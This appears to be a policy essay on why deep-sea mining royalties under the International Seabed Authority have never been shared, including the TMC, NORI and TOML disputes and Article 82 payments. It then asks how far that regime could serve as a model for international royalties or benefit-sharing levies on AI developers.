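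Other applications are at earlier stages. In June 2026 NOAA found that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. had substantially complied with the requirements for its exploration application (Schuler, 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying one of TMC's separate exploration applications without giving the public the relevant documents. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) calls this the first such certification since Trump took office.

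The United States had licensed very little in the Area. NOAA issued four exploration licences in the 1980s, but companies gave up two of them. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*, updated in July 2026, lists the remaining two, both issued in 1984 and now held by Lockheed Martin, and no commercial permits. The exploration leases that the administration awarded in November 2026 are in US federal waters, so the Authority has no claim to royalties from them. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reported that a company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre.

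A company with an American permit to mine might still struggle to find ships, lenders and refineries if members of the Authority strictly enforced their duty under Part XI. They must not recognise claims to minerals that a company takes outside Part XI, and Derrig argues that they should therefore keep their companies out of the supply chain. TMC may need those companies. Korea Zinc, which invested $85.2 million in TMC in 2025, could refine TMC's metal, but South Korea is a member of the Authority. It is far from clear that South Korea and other members would enforce their duty strictly.

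### The NORI and TOML cases

TMC also owns NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), which hold exploration contracts with the Authority in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The areas that TMC's American subsidiary has applied for overlap substantially with the areas those contracts cover.

In July 2025 the Council asked for more information from contractors that might be breaking their obligations. By March 2026 its technical commission had singled out two of them, NORI and TOML. It wanted to know whether they had directly or indirectly helped anyone take minerals outside the Convention, or shared data from their contracts. The companies said that the Authority had not explained the legal basis for its suspicions or heard from them before naming them. In June they took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in the Chamber's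 first contentious cases.

NORI asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry and to stop it from affecting an application to extend its contract, which was about to expire. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber gave both companies more limited protection. The NORI order, summarised in ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), let the inquiry continue but required the Authority to follow due process and give the company enough information to answer its questions. It also required both sides to avoid making the dispute worse. The judges said they could review whether the Authority followed a fair procedure, but would not make its discretionary decisions for it.

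These orders were provisional. The Chamber has yet to decide whether the Authority acted unlawfully, or whether TMC's American applications put NORI or TOML in breach of contract. Antsygina notes in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that the breach question may depend on whether the judges treat TMC's subsidiaries as separate companies or as one group. Greenpeace's Louisa Casson called the litigation a "distraction tactic". Antsygina thinks it is partly strategic, but also a genuine and partly successful defence of contractors' rights.

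Soon after the order, the Council extended NORI's contract for five years from 22 July. TOML's expires in January 2027. The Authority can still suspend or end a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations, but if it did, TMC could carry on with its American application, and the Authority would lose one of the contractors most likely to pay it a royalty soon. If it does nothing, other companies can keep a contract with the Authority as insurance while they seek better terms from the United States. Impossible Metals has already applied to both.

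### Which explanation fits which years

Weak profits best explain why no royalty was shared in the first few decades, and the American licensing system provides a rough test of this. From 1988 a US company could have mined without joining the Authority or waiting for its regulations, and it would have owed a seabed tax of at most 0.75%, and later none, but no company mined. The test is imperfect because investors may have worried that other countries would challenge their rights, a concern Congress gave as a reason for passing the 1980 act. But American companies had some protection in the 1980s, when other industrial countries respected their licences, and half of the licences still lapsed.

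It is harder to say whether mining would be profitable now. TMC lost about $320 million in 2025, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026*, but a company waiting for permission to mine would probably lose money anyway. Its share price rose more than 800% between January and October that year, which suggests investors saw the lack of permission as a major obstacle. They could be wrong about the costs, since no company has yet shown that it can collect and process these metals at a profit on a commercial scale.

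American absence explains much of the delay before 1994, when states had to renegotiate Part XI before the industrial countries would join, but much less of the delay over the next thirty years. The United States had no vote on the exploitation regulations after 1998, and the other industrial countries were members and could sponsor contractors. Since 2025, American policy has threatened the royalties more than it has delayed them. On Bombaka and Tippet's assumptions, each mine that operated outside the Authority would cost it about $37 million a year in royalties at first and about $160 million a year later.

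Environmental fears have mattered mainly since 2021, when Nauru's request set a deadline for regulating mining that had until then been a distant possibility. Most of the governments that now want a pause adopted that position after the request. Their opposition, combined with the consensus rule, probably explains much of the failure to finish the exploitation regulations. Negotiators also disagree about money, and some countries want to protect their mines on land.

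The difficulty of agreeing on sharing rules has probably caused the least delay so far. The Finance Committee developed its three formulas only in 2019 and 2020, about 25 years after the Authority opened, but it had little reason to hurry when there was no money to divide. No company has had a mining application refused for lack of a formula. The lack of agreement could cause more delay once the exploitation regulations are ready. If Jaeckel and van Doorn are right, the Authority would still be unable to approve a mine without sharing rules, and any single member of the Council could block those rules.

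## How well does the comparison with AI hold?

A seabed contractor takes minerals that no state owns from a place that no state governs. An AI developer trains its models on chips it has bought or rented, in data centres in a country that can already tax it. On the face of it, an international body would have nothing of its own to charge the developer for.

### Who owns what AI is made from?

One answer is that AI developers do take something that belongs to everyone, namely knowledge. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (July 2026), the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing directly to develop it. Of their five arguments, the closest to common heritage concerns the global tree of knowledge, their term for the ideas, data and methods that people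 have built up over millennia and the schools, laboratories and public institutions that keep adding to them. No company or country could have produced all this alone, and AI depends on it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh draw two claims from this. First, science is a shared practice in which people who use the common stock of knowledge should also give something back. They usually do this by publishing research, but where that would be dangerous or not go far enough, developers can share the material gains. Second, miners, teachers, transport workers and taxpayers all help make AI possible today, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that the wages and taxes companies already pay are a fair return.

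Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider an objection drawn from Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, who argued in 1974 that people do not usually owe anything for benefits they merely receive. In his example, neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. Someone who has enjoyed listening does not owe them a day's work as a result. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that, unlike the listener, AI developers actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and turn it into a commercial product.

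That seems a good answer to the charge of passivity, but it does not justify a levy. Nozick was asking what others may force a person to pay, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge in a footnote that someone might have a duty to contribute even if enforcing it would be wrong. They also leave open how much developers owe and whether everyone should get the same amount. Their argument therefore supports a moral claim, but a legal levy would still need a national law or a treaty. The argument could give governments a reason to adopt one. Common heritage was also only a moral and political claim when Pardo made his speech in 1967.

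The claim is still weaker than the one behind a seabed royalty. Once a contractor has lifted a lump of metal from the seabed, nobody else can have it, but a textbook is still there after a developer has trained a model on it, so an AI royalty could not be compensation for using up common property. It is also harder to show that everyone has a claim, including young children and people on remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that this might require a further premise, that humanity owns in common some of the natural resources used to make technology. Otherwise they argue on practical grounds that it is best to share widely because nobody could trace each person's contribution.

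Governments have been reluctant to accept that further premise. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, they could not agree to share revenue even from the seabed within 200 nautical miles of their coasts, though they did agree to share some revenue from the seabed further out.

### Paying for a resource that a state controls

A coastal state controls the minerals of its continental shelf, the underwater extension of its land, which in some places continues well past 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres). Article 82 of the Convention, reproduced in the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *United Nations convention on the law of the sea*, requires the state to pay, in cash or in kind, for what it extracts beyond that distance. The state owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site. It owes 1% of the value or volume of production in the sixth year, and the rate rises by one percentage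 point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth year and stays there. For a site producing $1 billion of oil a year, the state would owe $10 million in year six and $70 million a year from year twelve.

A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral is exempt. The payments go through the Authority, which must share them equitably among the Convention's parties, taking particular account of the least developed and landlocked countries.

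Article 82, which covers the outer continental shelf, fits AI better than the rules for the Area do, because the state controls the resource and owes the payments itself. Under an AI version, the United States would owe other countries a percentage of the value of AI production on its territory, and could decide whether to collect the money from companies. No international body would need to license the developers. But the other countries would have to trust the American figures, and they would have little recourse if the payments stopped. The seabed negotiators could not agree on a proposal to let the Authority act against states that failed to pay.

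Harrison's *Offshore Oil Development in Uncharted Legal Waters* (2018) sets out two explanations for why coastal states accepted the payments. The usual one is that they did so in return for other countries recognising their rights beyond 200 nautical miles. Harrison finds that the historical record contradicts this in Canada's case. Canada had been issuing exploration permits since the 1960s, some for areas more than 350 nautical miles out, and insisted throughout the negotiations that it already held these rights. The second explanation is that Canada accepted the payments in return for the Convention as a whole, which also helped it manage its fisheries, protect its nickel mines and secure freedom of navigation.

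The second account is more useful for AI. Nobody disputes that the United States has jurisdiction over data centres in Virginia, so it has no reason to pay for recognition. It might accept a levy as part of a larger agreement that it wanted for other reasons.

No state has yet had to pay under Article 82. Canadian officials expect the first payments to come from Bay du Nord, a planned oil project about 500 kilometres off Newfoundland. In its *Market Snapshot*, the National Energy Board once expected production to start in 2025. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Bay du Nord oil project clears final regulatory hurdle* (2026), the Norwegian company Equinor will decide next year whether to go ahead and now expects first oil in 2031. Canada would then owe its first payment for production in about 2036, more than fifty years after states adopted the Convention.

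Canada has already argued over who should bear the cost. CP24's *Ottawa agrees to cover Bay du Nord oil project's UN fees* (2026) reports that the federal government agreed in March 2026 to pay the fees, which provincial officials said could reach C$1 billion. Danielle LaBrash of the International Institute for Sustainable Development called this a subsidy from Canadians to an international oil company. Norway and the United States have planned to charge the companies, but Norway would let them deduct the payment when calculating their petroleum tax, and the United States, if it joined the Convention, would credit it against their royalties. Harrison concludes that the money ultimately has to come out of what governments would otherwise collect. Taxpayers could likewise end up paying for an AI levy on states, leaving the companies' profits unaffected.

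The five free years may also be more generous than they look. Natural Resources Canada's *Bay du Nord agreement advances responsible energy development in Canada* (2026) gives a production capacity of at least 160,000 barrels a day. At that rate from the start, the project would produce 292 million barrels before Canada owed anything, nearly three quarters of Equinor's minimum estimate of 400 million. Actual production would probably build up more slowly, and Equinor could connect more fields. But a similar exemption would be far worse for AI, where a model can be out of date within a year. If the five years started again with each new model, a levy would raise almost nothing.

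### What to charge

An inspector can weigh and test seabed minerals as they come aboard a ship, and metals such as copper and nickel have published prices. The gains from AI are spread among chipmakers, cloud companies, developers and users, and much of the gain never appears as revenue.

Suppose a law firm pays a developer $100 for work that would otherwise have cost it $1,000. The firm or its clients keep most of the gain. Out of the $100, the developer pays a cloud company $60, and the cloud company spends $30 of that on chips. A 2% royalty on sales by the developer, the cloud company and the chipmaker would raise $3.80. A single company that made its own chips and ran its own data centres would owe only $2 for the same work, so the royalty would give companies a reason to merge.

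Charging only the developer avoids that problem, but it might miss most of the economic rent if the chipmaker captures it. Companies could instead deduct what they pay their suppliers, as they do under a value added tax. The total would then stay at $2 and all three would contribute, but the collector would have to check their purchases as well as their sales.

Measuring revenue is at least possible, since companies already report it and governments already tax it. In 2020 Britain introduced a 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million. A royalty on that revenue at the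 same 2% rate would have raised $340 million, or about four cents for every person on Earth. Neither a levy on operating profit nor the Windfall Clause, which applies only at much higher profits, would have raised anything.

Four cents is very little, but four such quarters would raise $1.36 billion from a single company. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more than Bombaka and Tippet's estimate of the annual royalties from six seabed mines in their most productive years.

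The royalty would also have increased Anthropic's operating loss by 60% if the company had absorbed the whole cost. It would probably have passed some of the cost on to customers, including those in the countries the royalty was meant to help. A seabed contractor would find this harder because it would compete with land-based mines that do not pay the royalty.

A different weakness of the profit levy is that it can raise nothing while a company is growing fast. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter, but that profit disappeared as revenue then grew by about 47%, so the levy would have fallen to zero. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Some of the missing profit may therefore have gone to its computing suppliers, which a levy on AI developers alone would not reach.

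### What could an AI body offer in return?

In return for royalties, the Authority gives a contractor the exclusive right to mine an area and ownership of the metal, and other members will recognise that ownership. The Metals Company could struggle to find a refinery for metal mined under an American permit, which suggests that this recognition has value. AI developers do not need an international body's permission to train a model, and they already own what they make.

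A seabed contractor pays for permission to mine, whereas *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, proposes that the leading state compensate other countries for their restraint. The United States would offer them money, monitored access to its advanced models or help with their security. In return, they would adopt safety rules and help stop dangerous AI from spreading, or agree not to race for the lead. The essay compares this to the Marshall Plan, through which American aid to Europe after the Second World War also served American interests.

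That gives the United States a reason to pay, but it changes who is likely to receive the money. The countries with the most to offer in return are those that could build dangerous systems themselves or interrupt the supply of chips, such as China and Taiwan. Zambia has much less to offer, although it is the kind of country the seabed rules are supposed to favour. It would have some bargaining power if safety rules had to cover every country, since developers could otherwise move to wherever the rules were weakest. That bargaining power is probably small while few countries have the chips and electricity to train a leading model.

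Money might not be enough to win the largest concessions. The essay suggests that if the United States wanted China to stop its most advanced AI development, it might also have to share power, for example by giving China a say in decisions about American models. China would also need to believe that the United States would keep its word. A treaty, outside inspections or valuable assets held by a third party could help, but the essay acknowledges that a country with a decisive lead in AI might be able to break its promises with few consequences. This is a particular problem for a royalty because most payments would fall due after the other countries had given up their own programmes.

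Dennis and colleagues see some promise in making benefits conditional on following safety rules, but warn that the competing interests of leading states and companies may make benefit sharing intractable. Export controls on advanced chips, for example, already restrict what other countries can obtain. They also warn that powerful states could use the benefits to pressure weaker ones. That risk seems greater with access to models, which a government or company can cut off at once, than with a share of revenue fixed by treaty.

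Other governments control AI companies' access to customers in their countries. If enough of them made payment a condition of selling AI there, they would have a power similar to the Authority's power to grant or refuse a contract. Using it could be expensive, because local businesses would lose access to the models of any company that refused to pay, and the United States might retaliate with tariffs.

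### Would royalties compromise the regulator?

The Authority has to organise mining, share the proceeds and protect the marine environment. Critics argue that these duties conflict and that it has put mining first. An official review in 2016 found that the Authority was not yet fulfilling its duty to ensure that activities in the Area benefited mankind. Critics also object that its payment models protect contractors' expected profits but leave out the cost of environmental damage. If contractors had to cover that cost, they could not afford to pay as much in royalties, so stricter environmental rules could leave less money to share.

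The Authority has never received royalties, so its record does not show that royalty income causes this bias. Its mandate to organise mining could be enough to explain it. Royalties could make the bias stronger, since members would pay lower contributions and expect a share of the remaining income. But some members have so far supported a moratorium, which would delay their own payments.

An AI body that both approved models and depended on royalties for its funding would face a sharper conflict. On the figures above, stopping Anthropic's sales for a quarter would cost the body $340 million. Governments that had come to rely on their share of the royalties might also object, including those of countries with no AI companies. The body might reason that a serious accident would damage the industry and cost the body far more in the long run, but it would probably give more weight to next year's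 budget.

The obvious remedy is to separate the collector from the regulator. Article 82 already does this, because the Authority only passes on the money and has no say in how Canada regulates drilling. But national governments would still have a conflict of interest. Canada has promised to help reduce the financial risks of Bay du Nord, and the province, which shares responsibility for approving the project, is considering buying 10% of it. Countries with large AI companies already have similar reasons to regulate them lightly, such as tax revenue and military advantage. Sharing royalties internationally would give some of the same incentive to countries that now have little to lose from strict rules.

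### The Moon and Intelsat

The other main precedent for common heritage, the 1979 Moon Agreement, has had even less success than the seabed regime. It declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and called for an international regime to manage them, but states never created one. Mirasola, in *Common Heritage as Public Trust*, blames fears of redistribution and notes that no spacefaring nation has joined. Bird (2025), in *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined*, counts seventeen parties, compared with forty-seven for the American-led Artemis Accords, whose members must share scientific data but not money. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) prefers a different model, Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964. It tentatively proposes that countries invest in a joint project to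 develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. They would vote according to their shares, with 52% for the United States. The project would reserve 10% of its shares for all countries that agreed not to train rival frontier models, half divided equally among them and half by population. These countries would receive returns as part-owners, which makes the plan more like the Enterprise than a royalty. The plan offers the United States more than the seabed regime did, since the United States could decide most questions alone, but the body deciding whether to release a model would also profit from releasing it.
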